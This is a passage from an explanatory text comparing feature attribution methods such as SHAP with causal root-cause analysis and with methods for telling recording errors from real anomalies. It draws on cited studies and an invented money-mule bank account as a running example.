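Flaxman and colleagues compare attributions directly with true causal effects. They define an input's intervention effect as the change in the average outcome when somebody sets the input from one standard deviation below its mean to one above, measured in standard deviations of the outcome. They then simulated five small causal graphs, 50 times each with different strengths. For each graph they computed SHAP values for a model trained to predict the outcome, and the estimates of their own method, FADO. The everyday examples in this table are only illustrations:

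| Pattern | Input examined | True effect | SHAP | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | Rainfall, as a cause of the river level | 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Confounded input | Ice-cream sales, which rise with drownings in hot weather | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mediator chain, start | Training, which improves fitness and so race results | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Mediator chain, middle | Fitness, which improves race results | 1.58 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
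| Effect of the outcome | A prescription that follows an illness | 0 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Common effect | A hospital stay that either an injury or an infection can cause, with infection as the outcome | 0 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

SHAP values are on a different scale from the true effects, so they are best compared with one another.

SHAP correctly identifies the direct cause as important and the confounded input as unimportant. The second result holds only because the model also receives the common cause as an input. A model given ice-cream sales but not temperature would rely on the sales, and SHAP would identify them as important.

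Feature attribution and causal explanation can disagree when one feature affects the outcome through another. Suppose training improves a runner's fitness, which in turn improves race results. Both methods treat fitness as important, but they disagree about training. Once the model knows how fit a runner is, hours of training add almost nothing to the prediction, so their SHAP value is close to zero. A coach might wrongly conclude from this that training doesn't matter. An analyst looking for a root cause can make the same mistake, because the root cause is at the start of the chain, where training is in this example.

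In the last two patterns, the SHAP values do not match the causal effects. Changing the prescription would not change the illness, and changing the hospital stay would not change the infection. Yet SHAP assigns 0.52 to the prescription and 0.53 to the hospital stay, as much as it assigns to the direct cause, so an analyst could not identify the real cause from the SHAP values alone.

Flaxman and colleagues trained FADO, a neural network, on simulated datasets. They generated each dataset from a structural causal model, so they knew the true effect of every input, and they trained the network to predict those effects from the data. On new simulations, FADO's estimates had correlations of 0.79 to 0.98 with the true effects across eight settings, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for SHAP. LiNGAM, an older method, did slightly better than FADO where LiNGAM's assumptions held (linear relations, non-normal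 noise, and no hidden common causes) and mostly much worse elsewhere. FADO is better at ranking causes than at measuring their effects, and in the table it estimates the direct cause at half its true strength.

To prove that an ideal version of the method converges on the true effects, Flaxman and colleagues assume that:

- with enough data, the method settles on the correct distribution of the observed variables;
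- causal models that generate nearly the same data also have nearly the same effects;
- the effects have an upper limit.

The middle assumption matters most, and it can fail completely. Suppose two normally distributed variables, X and Y, have a correlation of 0.6. The effect of X on Y is 1.2 if X causes Y and 0 if Y causes X, but the data look identical in both cases, however many rows there are. The safest guess is 0.6, because its squared error is 0.36 in both cases and any other guess has a larger error in one of them. As this would suggest, FADO's correlations were lowest for linear models with normally distributed noise (0.79) and models with hidden common causes (0.83). FADO also requires real data to resemble the simulations, and its main version handles only 15 inputs.

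### An input that records earlier suspicion

For risk scores, the most troublesome pattern is probably a feature that is an effect of the outcome. The count of earlier police orders in OCBC's model is an example. If the police noticed last year that a customer was a mule and put an order on file, that order is a consequence of the conduct the model is meant to detect. It helps prediction, so a large attribution correctly describes the model. But deleting the order from the file would lower the score without changing the customer's conduct.

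An analyst who reads "high score, mainly because of earlier police orders" can easily count the suspicion behind those orders twice, once from the orders themselves and again from the score, which seems to be independent evidence.

The causal graph depends on whether the outcome is a person's conduct or the label an investigator gives them. An investigator who sees an old order may confirm a new case more readily. The order would then be a direct cause of the label "confirmed mule", but not of the person being a mule. So even a perfect estimate of what influences the label could mislead an analyst about the person.

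We cannot rely on software to catch such inputs either. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a marketing experiment that sent an e-mail to randomly chosen customers and recorded who then visited a website. They added a column that was the outcome plus noise. SHAP ranked this column first. FADO, which had handled the simulated version of the pattern perfectly, estimated the column's effect at 1.03, when the true effect was 0. It estimated the effect of the e-mail at −0.01, while the experiment gave 0.22. Someone who knows when and why the bank fills in each field would spot such a column at once.

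### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods often explain the same prediction differently. Of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% reported running into such disagreements in their daily work. According to Sarpong and Commey, the paper compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

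Some of this disagreement is harmless. For example, the invented account's inflow got 50 points against one reference and 0 against another. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually ill-posed. But an analyst who receives two lists without their assumptions can't tell whether they differ because they were computed for different questions or because of an error.

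*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes reducing this conflict during training, by letting developers control how much the explanations disagree. This could spare analysts some confusion, but agreement between methods would not give them more evidence about the account, because every method works from the same model and the same row of inputs.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

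Attributions also have limits as descriptions of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether someone who sees only an attribution can work out how the model behaves near the case, such as whether the score would rise or fall if the inflow were slightly larger. They consider methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the reference. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get on its own.

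A feature attribution does not show the analyst whether the score would rise or fall if an input changed. For example, an invented model whose only input is the weekly inflow gives a score of 5 at 300 pounds and 95 at 9,000, and the score keeps rising after that. A second model gives the same two scores, but its score peaks at 8,000 pounds and then declines, perhaps because very large sums usually come from house sales. With 300 pounds as the reference, completeness requires both models to attribute 90 points to an inflow of 9,000 pounds. Yet if the inflow were 9,500 pounds, the first model's score would be higher and the second's would be lower.

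The theorem generalises this example. Take any two ways in which the model might respond to one input near the case, and any test that uses only the attribution to decide between them. Call the test's sensitivity its chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and its specificity its chance of recognising the first, each taken for the least favourable model. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

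No test based on a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better trade-off between sensitivity and specificity than a coin toss, which achieves one half on each. The proof takes any local behaviour and any attribution and constructs a model that has both.

The result assumes that the input varies continuously around the case, with part of the reference population lying further away. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a simple function made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption. The two-input model of the invented account fails the first, because its inputs are only true or false. Models built from decision trees, like OCBC's, change in steps, so the theorem does not strictly cover them, although we could build the inflow example from steps just as well.

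Sarpong and Commey describe Bilodeau and colleagues' result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but the proof is narrower than that. Attributions generally identify the behaviour of linear models. A model's slope at a given case correctly shows how the model responds to very small changes. Even if a guarantee fails for the worst model in a family, that failure may matter little for the model a bank uses.

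Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how well feature attribution methods typically perform. They trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or at finding the inputs to which the output was sensitive. Simpler local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

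The models in the theorem's proof can be as simple as the two inflow curves. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) therefore undersells the theorem by calling it unsurprising that a simple linear summary cannot capture a very complex model. The paper also shows that attribution to single features already fails for very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and it proposes attributing the output to groups instead. For the invented account, that might mean reporting 90 points for A and B together, which would at least avoid splitting up the 60 points that appear only when both are present.

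A Shapley value near zero does not generally mean that an input is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite clinical trial research that made this inference and concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' measured survival. An auditor who wants to know whether a score depends on a customer's postcode should change the postcode many times, keep everything else fixed, and watch the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated querying because it tests the dependence directly.

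### "Had the inflow been 2,000 pounds"

A counterfactual explanation states the result of such a query: "The score would have been low had the inflow been 2,000 pounds." This is true of the invented account. Ten times the usual inflow is 3,000 pounds, so A no longer holds at 2,000 pounds, and the model gives 15 if B is unchanged. The analyst can check this quickly, and the result doesn't depend on averages or orderings.

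The sentence describes the model's response to another row of data, although it sounds like a description of another course of events. What would have happened depends on which explanation is true. With 2,000 pounds to launder, a knowing mule might have forwarded 1,800 and kept 200. The score would have been 15, nobody would have looked, and the account holder would have been just as culpable. A deceived mule would have left the same record. Someone who sold a cheaper car might have waited a month before buying another, in which case B would not have held either and the score would have been 5. If the bank had posted another customer's money to the account by mistake, a smaller amount would not have changed what the account holder did.

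The counterfactual is also poor advice. An honest customer can hardly sell a car for less to lower a risk score, but a money mule could easily take the 9,000 pounds in five weekly payments of 1,800 and forward each one the same day. Every payment would score 15, and all of the stolen money would still get through.

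## Tracing an anomaly through a causal model

The analyst needs a model of how money moves through an account to work out what the invented account would have looked like without the 9,000 pounds, and the bank's scoring model doesn't provide one. Root cause analysis uses a structural causal model for this, which lets the analyst separate the original anomaly from its ordinary consequences.

Janzing and colleagues proposed a formal method for tracing an anomaly through a causal model in 2019. The same four researchers published a revised version under the same title in 2022, with Kailash Budhathoki as first author. Several later methods extend it, and others use it as a benchmark.

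### Unusual, and unusual given its causes

New Jumbles Rock is a river gauge in Lancashire, just below the point where the Hodder, the Calder and the Ribble meet. On 16 March 2019 its reading was 9.58 standard deviations from the average, but flows at the gauges upstream were also very high. Janzing and colleagues had fitted a linear regression to daily readings from 2010 to 2018. Given the upstream flows, the reading at New Jumbles Rock was only 2.39 standard deviations from the regression's prediction, so the extreme value came mostly from upstream.

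The conditional outlier score measures this second kind of surprise. It has the same form as the score S for a single variable, except that the probability now covers only cases whose direct causes had the same values:

S(y | x) = −log P(f(Y) ≥ f(y) | X = x)

Here X stands for the direct causes of Y. We don't condition on the effects of Y because they can predict it without explaining it. For example, the payment of 8,100 pounds can be predicted exactly from the payee's bank statement, which shows the same amount coming in, but the statement doesn't show why the money left.

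A small example shows how the two kinds of score can disagree. Suppose a web page's delay Y is the sum of a delay X in the database and a delay N in the web server itself:

Y = X + N

X and N are independent, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average, so both follow a standard normal distribution. One day the database delay is x = 2 and the server adds 1, so y = 3. The standard deviation of Y is √2, so y is 3/√2, or about 2.12, standard deviations above average. That makes Y a stronger outlier than X, and an engineer who investigated the most extreme reading first would start with the web server. But when the database delay is 2, a page delay of 3 or more happens about 16% of the time. In one-sided scores with natural logarithms, S(y) is 4.08 and S(x) is 3.78, but S(y | x) is only 1.84.

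### From normal data to a root cause

The equation for a variable, together with the distribution of its noise, is the variable's mechanism. Janzing and colleagues' method looks for mechanisms that behaved abnormally, in five steps:

1. Draw the causal graph. For delays in a web shop, engineers often take the map of which service calls which and reverse its arrows, because requests travel from the website to the database and delays travel back.
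2. Fit each mechanism on normal data, for instance with a regression that predicts the variable from its direct causes. The prediction errors show how the noise is normally distributed.
3. Recover the noise values of the flagged case. If noise simply adds to the prediction, each one is the observed value minus the predicted value.
4. Compute how unusual each noise value is, which gives each variable's conditional outlier score.
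5. Choose the variable whose extreme value needs explaining, the target, and divide its anomaly score among the noise terms by Shapley values.

In the last step, the software treats a noise term as present by keeping its value from the flagged case, and as absent by drawing a new value from the distribution it normally follows. It then recalculates everything downstream and checks how often the target comes out at least as extreme as before. The 2022 version describes this as the counterfactual question of whether the target would still have been an outlier if this variable's mechanism had behaved normally. Because the equations recalculate the downstream values, the software never has to score an outflow of 8,100 pounds alongside an inflow of 300, as it might when computing a marginal feature attribution.

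For the web page, there are four combinations:

| Kept at the day's value | Probability that Y is at least 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.7% | 4.08 |
| X only | 15.9% | 1.84 |
| N only | 2.3% | 3.78 |
| X and N | 100% | 0 |

Fixing X first reduces the score from 4.08 to 1.84, a drop of 2.24. If N is already fixed, fixing X reduces the score by 3.78. The average is 3.01, so 74% of the score is attributed to the database. Fixing N, the server's own noise, reduces the score by 0.29 or 1.84 depending on the order, for an average of 1.07. The engineer should look at the database first.

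Only a rare event can get a large contribution. PyWhy's *Anomaly Attribution*, a guide to the open-source software DoWhy, illustrates this with two dice, one with four sides and one with 100. The probability that both show a 1 is one in 400. The score is log 400 = log 4 + log 100, so the four-sided die accounts for 23% of it and the 100-sided die for 77%. A contribution can be negative. For example, an unusually fast web server would have made the page's delay less extreme on the day the database was slow.

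The guide also applies the method to a chain of four variables, X → Y → Z → W. It sets the noise in Y, which normally has a standard deviation of 1, to 5, making Y, Z and W all anomalous. For the target W, the software assigns 7.41 to Y, 0.60 to X and almost nothing to Z or W itself. SHAP did roughly the opposite in Flaxman and colleagues' chain from training to fitness to race results, giving training almost no credit. The DoWhy example demonstrates the method but doesn't test it, because the data came from the same simple kind of model that the software then fitted.

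### The flagged account

In the simplest causal graph of the invented account, an arrow runs from the week's inflow to its outflow. Let the outflow be the money that leaves within a day of arriving, so that

outflow = share passed on × inflow

The share is the outflow's own noise term, and in the flagged week it was 8,100 ÷ 9,000 = 90%. Suppose the bank's records of comparable accounts, again with invented figures, show the following:

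| Event in a normal week | Frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Outflow of 8,100 pounds or more | 1 in 4,000 | 8.29 |
| Inflow of 9,000 pounds or more | 1 in 2,000 | 7.60 |
| Share of 90% or more | 1 in 5 | 1.61 |

The outflow is the rarest of these, but its conditional score given the inflow is only 1.61. The same averaging as before divides the outflow's score of 8.29 into 7.14 for the inflow and 1.15 for the share. The inflow therefore accounts for about 86% of the outflow's score, so the main question is why the money arrived rather than why so much left.

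This result depends heavily on the "1 in 5" figure. In most of the weeks behind it, the account holders received a few hundred pounds and spent most of it at once, perhaps on rent. The calculation assumes that people treat 9,000 pounds the same way. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, call the full causal method statistically ill-posed because it uses regression models where there are hardly any data. If only one in 50 customers who received such a sum sent on 90% of it within a day, the conditional score would be 3.91, and the speed of the outflow would need its own explanation. An analyst should check the fitted mechanism against actual windfalls, even if the bank has only a few dozen.

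### Tests with a known graph

Janzing and colleagues tested conditional scores on 190 random causal graphs with 18 variables each. Every variable had a 15% chance of an abnormal shift in its noise, and the task was to find the shifted variables. Conditional scores did better than unconditional ones at every strength of shift, partly because the test was built around shifts in noise, which are what conditional scores measure. The river data can't be used for the same check because nobody knows the true root causes of those readings.

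The Shapley step becomes expensive with many variables. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers*, replace it with a method called SIREN. The "score" in the paper's title is a technical term for the slope of the log probability density, which indicates the direction in which a value becomes more normal. SIREN still needs a known causal graph, and it works as follows:

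1. Fit the mechanisms and recover the noise values of the flagged case, as before.
2. Train a small neural network for each variable to estimate the slope for its noise.
3. Move the noise values from the flagged case towards the normal range in many small, partly random steps.
4. At each step, multiply the slope by the distance moved, and use the causal graph to work out the effect on the target.
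5. Add up the results for each noise term, and average over many such paths.

After training, SIREN no longer needs the normal data, which could matter to an organisation that cannot keep customer records for long.

Nguyen and colleagues compared it with older methods on random graphs of 50 to 100 variables, simulated delays in a web shop and a simulated supply chain. They created the root causes by disturbing the noise, usually of one to three variables. They scored each method by NDCG, which is 100 when the true root causes are at the top of the list. One of the older methods, CIRCA, ranks variables by how far each is from the value predicted from its direct causes.

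| Method | Random graphs, average | Web shop, average | Supply chain, top rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Shapley method of Janzing and colleagues | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| CIRCA | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Largest unconditional z-score | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

Ranking by the unconditional z-score came last each time. SIREN had a large advantage on the complicated random graphs, where it was better at finding a second and third root cause, but none in the web shop, where delays simply add up. The results also varied a lot between runs. CIRCA's average of 71.0 has a standard deviation of 41.6, so it was probably either right or badly wrong in each run.

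A fault can also lie in the connection between two variables, such as a failing router between two servers. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives each arrow in the graph its own noise. Its method estimates the strength of each connection from a batch of abnormal cases and compares it with normal operation. A bank with one strange week from one customer has no such batch, so it couldn't tell whether the customer's spending now responds more strongly to income or whether something else happened that week.

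### When nobody knows the graph

A company can usually find out which of its services call one another, but causal graphs of customers' finances are harder to obtain. One option is to learn the graph from data. In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis*, Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) do this to explain large errors in a model's predictions. They estimate a graph linking the inputs, the predicted quantity and the prediction error, then apply Janzing and colleagues' Shapley method to the error.

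In their main simulation, the researchers added a large disturbance to one of three inputs, X₁, which also affected X₂, the most useful input for prediction. Over 50 trials, the causal method gave X₁ the largest attribution. LIME, likelihood compensation and three other methods that ignore causal structure rarely did, and mostly gave the largest attribution to X₂. The simulation used only one small graph, and the algorithm had 10,000 normal observations to learn from. The causal method also had difficulty when the disturbance was smaller than the average of the normal noise.

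Other researchers try to do without a graph. They start from a result by Janzing and colleagues that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. If one variable has a score of at least c, the probability that another has a score of at least c + Δ is no more than e^(−Δ), so a score at least 3 higher has a probability of at most 5%. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) derives a more general form of this principle by extending Levin's law of randomness conservation, a theorem of algorithmic information theory.

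In the conference version of Okati and colleagues' paper, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) use the principle to find root causes from unconditional scores alone, even when there is only one abnormal case. A variable with a low score is unlikely to have caused a much higher score elsewhere, so the search can begin with the highest scores. They prove this for polytrees, graphs with at most one route between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows.

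The principle is useful when the gap between scores is large. In the invented account, the outflow scores 8.29 and the inflow 7.60. A gap of 0.69 can occur up to half the time under the bound, so it is no evidence against the inflow as the cause. A program that picked the highest score would select the outflow as the cause.

Pham (2026), in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, shows that even large gaps can mislead. Suppose a service calls a database nine times in a row for each request, and every call is slower than usual by the same amount. The total delay is nine times the delay of one call, but the normal variation of the total is only √9 = 3 times as large. Measured in standard deviations, the service therefore looks three times as anomalous as the database that caused the problem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem limits the effect of one unusual value and here nine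 calls are slow together. But a monitoring system that records the delay per call would show a weak outlier at the database and a strong one at the service.

Pham's own method, CIE, replaces the graph by dividing each component's measurements into external ones, such as response time, which are visible to other components, and internal ones, such as memory use, which are not. If components affect one another only through what is externally visible, a faulty component should look abnormal on both kinds of measurement, while a component affected by another's fault should look abnormal only on the external ones. CIE computes z-scores relative to the period before the failure and ranks components by the sum of their highest internal and highest external scores.

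Pham tested CIE on 735 faults that researchers had injected into three cloud applications with 12 to 64 components each. CIE ranked the faulty component first in 68% of cases, averaged across fault types. CIRCA reached 56% and DoWhy's version of Janzing and colleagues' method reached 49%, both with graphs learned from the data. Score-Ordering, the simplest method from Orchard and colleagues' paper, reached 11%.

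Much of that last gap may come from how the programs estimated rarity. A program that scores a value by counting how many of 1,000 normal observations were at least as extreme gives the same score to every value beyond the largest observation, so all the badly affected components tie for first place. CIE's accuracy fell to 14% when Pham gave it scores of this kind. The z-score avoids these ties because it keeps growing, but it lacks the common scale that makes the scores S comparable across variables.

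CIE has weaknesses too. The internal measurements of healthy components did not stay normal in about a third of the cases, and its theoretical guarantee does not cover network faults, which make up another third of the benchmark. Pham also chose the method's settings on the same data he used to evaluate it. CIE would be even harder to apply to bank customers, because the "internal" state that matters most is what the customer knows.

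All these methods assume that causes do not form loops, but in finance they often do, for example when two accounts send money back and forth. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows that, with linear equations and a strong enough disturbance, an investigator can narrow the search to a short list without knowing the graph. The list contains the true root causes, plus any of their direct causes that lie on a loop with them. This may be nearly as useful as a single name, and it better reflects what the data can establish.

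### Testing a graph with one unusual event

A causal trace through a wrong graph can look as convincing as one through the right graph. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, use outliers to detect wrong graphs. If a graph is correct and an anomaly began at one known variable, every other variable should have an unremarkable value given its direct causes, so large conditional scores at those variables are evidence against the graph.

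In the slow web page example, suppose an engineer deliberately slowed the database to x = 2, so the anomaly is known to have begun at X. Under the correct graph, X → Y, the page's delay has a conditional score of 1.84, which corresponds to a probability of 16%, and the test does not reject the graph. Under the reversed graph, Y → X, the page's delay has no causes, so its conditional score is the full 4.08, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. At the usual 5% level, the test rejects the reversed graph from this one event. With more variables, the researchers combine the scores, in one version using the same correction that keeps a sum of many unrelated scores from looking unusual.

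On simulated graphs of 20 variables with some of the connections scrambled, the tests rejected fewer graphs as the share of correct connections rose. A competing approach, which learned a graph from the data and rejected any graph not equivalent to it, rejected almost every graph, including the true one.

Using a map of which service calls which as a substitute for a causal graph is common but seems risky. Janzing and colleagues illustrated their method in 2022 using such a map with the arrows reversed. Orchard, Faller and Janzing later tested the same kind of graph on PetShop, a dataset of performance problems that researchers introduced into a cloud application. Under heavy traffic, the tests rejected the graph for almost every anomaly. On light measurements from the Causal Chambers, a laboratory apparatus whose causal structure is well understood, the tests rejected the apparatus's graph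 no more often than expected by chance. The versions of the tests for real data use unconditional scores and assume a polytree, so some of the PetShop rejections may have occurred because that assumption failed.

These tests are valid only if nobody selected the event because it looked anomalous, so a bank could not simply run them on accounts that its system flagged for that reason. The tester must also know where the anomaly began, or at least the maximum number of root causes. The tests would be better suited to a payroll mistake that paid some customers twice. The bank would know that the anomaly began with the inflow, and could check whether the outflows that followed were normal given the extra money.

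### Causes outside the graph

On 13 March 2019, three days before the peak at New Jumbles Rock, the conditional scores were very high at all four river gauges. Janzing and colleagues suggest heavy rain that morning as a possible explanation. Rain was not in their graph, so the method could only flag an unlikely event at every gauge at once. They state in the 2022 version that the method assumes the root causes are among the variables analyzed. If they aren't, someone has to add the missing variables and search again.

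The simple graph of the invented account has a similar gap. The reason for the payments affects the inflow, and it also affects how much of the money leaves:

- reason for the payments → inflow → outflow
- reason for the payments → share passed on → outflow

A customer who sells one car to buy another receives a large sum and soon spends most of it. A fraudster sends a mule 9,000 pounds and tells them to forward 90%. In both cases, one hidden cause affects both the size of the inflow and the share of it that leaves the account, which breaks the assumption that the noise terms are independent. The split into 7.14 and 1.15 then divides the score between two effects of the same event. If the graph included the hidden cause, most of the 8.29 might be attributed to it. But the bank doesn't record this cause and has no normal data from which to fit its mechanism.

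The trace would also point to the inflow if the 9,000 pounds were a recording error, because the software treats the recorded value as real. Suhr and colleagues have a method for distinguishing such errors from real changes in the process.

What the account holder knew is another unmeasured cause, so the trace, like a feature attribution, is the same for a knowing mule and a deceived one. Evidence from cloud systems is a limited guide to mule accounts. Most tests of these methods use faults that researchers injected into software or simulations, whereas account holders, unlike servers, have beliefs about what they are forwarding and can split it into smaller amounts to avoid attention.

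The word "normal" can also mislead. Janzing and colleagues define it statistically, and contrast this with a philosophical account by Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock in which it can also mean conforming to an ethical norm. A customer who inherits 9,000 pounds and gives most of it to a charity the same day has done something statistically abnormal but not wrong. Misconduct that is common among comparable accounts would get a low score.

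The trace is still useful because the analyst now knows to find out who sent the 9,000 pounds before asking why the customer spent the money so quickly. If the sender was buying a car and has a receipt, the inquiry may end there. If the sender was the victim of a fraud, the bank can extend the graph back to the fraudster who arranged the transfer and correctly identify the root cause, though the account holder could still be either kind of mule.

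## Telling a recording error from a real event

The causal trace of the invented account leads back to the inflow, assuming that 9,000 pounds really arrived. But a bank can post a payment twice, mistype an amount or file a transaction under the wrong customer. If that happened here, the bank needs to correct its record, and there is nothing for the account holder to explain.

Suhr and colleagues studied when the data themselves can reveal such a mistake. A measurement anomaly is a normal event that was recorded wrongly, while a mechanistic anomaly is a correctly recorded event whose underlying process really changed.

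### Real values and recorded values

Their model gives every variable in a causal graph two values, a real one, Xⱼ*, and a recorded one, Xⱼ. In a normal case, the real value follows from the real values of its direct causes and its own noise, and the record matches it:

Xⱼ* = fⱼ(PAⱼ*, Nⱼ) and Xⱼ = Xⱼ*

An anomaly replaces one of these two equations with a value from outside:

| Type of case | Real value | Recorded value | Effects of the variable |
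|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Follows from its causes | Same as the real value | Normal |
| Measurement anomaly | Follows from its causes | Wrong | Normal |
| Mechanistic anomaly | Comes from outside the usual process | Same as the real value | Respond to the unusual value |

In this model, only real values affect other variables. A recording error therefore changes only that record, while an unusual real value also changes the variables that depend on it.

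Suhr and colleagues illustrate this with the graph W ← X → Y → Z. For an everyday version, let X be rainfall, W the water in a rain barrel, Y the level at a river gauge and Z the level at a second gauge downstream. After a heavy storm the barrel is full, as it should be, but gauge Y reads low. The reading at Z then matters:

- **Z is high.** The reading at Y breaks two relations, because it is too low for the rain and too low for the level downstream. A faulty gauge at Y would explain both.
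- **Z is low.** Only the relation between rainfall and Y is broken. The river really is low at Y, perhaps because someone closed a dam.

Other explanations are possible. If Z is high, a dam might have held back the water above Y while another source refilled the river below it. If Z is low, both gauges might have failed in the same direction. But each explanation needs two failures where one is enough, and Suhr and colleagues prefer the explanation with fewer failures unless the data strongly support the other. In their simulations, each type of anomaly affected a given variable in about 0.35% of cases, so two particular anomalies would coincide about once in 80,000 cases.

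This reasoning fails for a variable with no measured effects. If only gauge Z reads low, the gauge may be broken or the river may really have dropped there, and there is no measurement further downstream to tell which. Suhr and colleagues prove that, in their model, even unlimited data could not distinguish a recording error from a real event at such a variable.

### From the principle to a program

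With 15 variables, each of which may be normal, wrongly recorded, really changed or both, there are over a billion possible explanations of a single case. The researchers' program, CALI, takes a shortcut:

1. Fit each relation in the graph with a median regression, which a few wild values barely affect, and estimate how far normal cases stray from it.
2. Treat every case as normal to begin with.
3. For a value that fits badly, compute how much more probable the case becomes if the record is wrong. The real value is then unknown, so the program draws 100 plausible ones and averages over them.
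4. Compare this gain with the gain from assuming real changes at the same variable and at its direct effects.
5. Accept an anomaly only if the gain is larger than a penalty for adding it, and continue until no further anomaly is worth its penalty.

The penalty falls as the same diagnosis recurs, because a gauge that has already failed nine times is more likely to be at fault than one that has never failed. Among 2,000 cases, the part of the penalty that depends on frequency is 7.6 (in natural logarithms) for the first wrong record of a given variable and 5.3 for the tenth. The program also doesn't need a separate set of clean cases to learn from, which is useful for a bank that can't be sure which of its records are clean.

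On problems with three variables, where checking every combination was feasible, CALI nearly matched the exhaustive search and took 48 seconds instead of 1,191. On simulated data with 15 variables, it located root causes better than the methods it was compared with. When it also had to detect the anomalous cases, it reached an F1 score of up to 0.8 for shifts of at least four standard deviations. The F1 score is 1 if a method finds every root cause and raises no false alarms.

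On the Causal Chambers apparatus, CALI found roughly 90% of the root causes when it had the true graph. Reversing four arrows in that graph lowered this share by about 3 percentage points, and reversing 20 lowered it by 11 to 14. CALI did worse when it learned its own graph, because the learned graph contained fewer than a fifth of the true arrows. For strong disturbances, an autoencoder with Shapley values did better than CALI with the learned graph and as well as CALI with the true graph. Suhr and colleagues suggest that ignoring causal structure does little harm here because no path in the apparatus's graph is longer than two arrows.

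Root causes were much harder to find in protein measurements from human immune cells, because the disturbances were weak. CALI ranked only 19% of the true root causes at the top with the accepted biological graph and 24% with a learned one, and no other method exceeded 28%. But among the root causes it identified, CALI named the right type of anomaly in 86% of cases with the accepted graph and 90% with the learned one, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler rule, which assumes a recording error whenever none of the variable's effects looks unusual, was right in 66% and 85% of cases. The simpler rule did as well as CALI in simulations with extreme outliers, whose effects are easy to see. An analyst with an obvious anomaly may therefore only need to check the values of neighbouring variables in the graph.

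### Taxi rides

Suhr and colleagues also ran CALI on 5,000 New York taxi trips from January 2015 and published the most clear-cut results. One record gives a distance of 9.4 miles for a trip that lasted 12 seconds, cost $2.50 and ended almost where it began. To cover that distance in 12 seconds, the taxi would have had to travel at more than three times the speed of sound. The duration, fare and coordinates are all consistent with a very short trip, so the distance is almost certainly wrong.

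Two of the three leading mechanistic anomalies had a $52 fare that did not fit the distance or the time. These were airport rides, for which New York had a fixed fare, so the pricing process really was different and nobody had done anything wrong. The same would be true of the invented account if its owner had sold a car. Showing that an event was real rules out a recording error, but it doesn't show whether the owner knowingly acted as a money mule, was deceived into it, or made a lawful transaction.

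In the third case, a passenger apparently paid a $220 fare and a $44 tip for a 45-second trip that covered no distance. Suhr and colleagues call it possibly fraudulent because the tip and the total are consistent with the fare. But a driver who mistyped the fare could have left the same record, because a payment terminal calculates the total, and often a suggested tip, from whatever fare the driver enters. Suhr and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover records that affect later events. That is a serious gap for records about people, because people and computers act on them.

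### Checking the balance of the flagged account

Suppose the 9,000 pounds in the invented account appear as two payments of 4,500, and the analyst suspects that the bank posted one payment twice. The account opened the week with 600 pounds, so it would have held at most 5,100 and could not have sent 8,100 without an overdraft. The analyst would therefore have to assume a second error, such as a wrong amount for the outflow or a payment that the bank should have refused. If both payments were real, no second error would be necessary, because an outflow of 90% of the inflow is fairly common.

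The same check works for other suspected errors:

| Suspected error | Money really available | Could the account have sent 8,100 pounds? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,600 | Yes |
| The bank posted one payment of 4,500 twice | 5,100 | No |
| Someone typed 9,000 instead of 900 | 1,500 | No |
| Both the inflow and the outflow belong to another customer | 600 | It sent nothing, but the records look consistent |

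If the outflow is genuine, at least 7,500 pounds must have come in. That would still be 25 times the usual inflow, so a mistake in the size of the inflow can't explain the flag by itself.

The check can fail if the first error caused the second. If the doubled payment was in the ledger that the bank uses to approve payments, the ledger would have shown 9,600 pounds and the bank would have approved the 8,100, leaving the account 3,000 pounds short. The analyst should find out whether the monitoring system reads that ledger or a separate copy. If it reads that ledger, only the sending bank can confirm whether it made one payment or two.

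An error in the outflow is harder to detect because the outflow has no measured effects in the simple graph. If the customer sent 810 pounds and the record shows 8,100, condition B does not hold, and the score should be 25 rather than 95. Checking the closing balance won't reveal the error if the software calculates that balance by adding up the recorded transactions, because the balance will contain the same error. The payee's bank has an independent record of what arrived.

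Transactions filed under the wrong customer pass the balance check because they are real and consistent with each other: the other customer's inflow paid for that same customer's outflow. Counting failures doesn't help either, because a single filing mistake moved both values. To find the mistake, the analyst needs a record from outside the account, such as the account number on the sending bank's instruction or the login that authorised the outgoing payment. Asking the customer may be enough, since they would know nothing about either payment.

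### The Post Office's missing money

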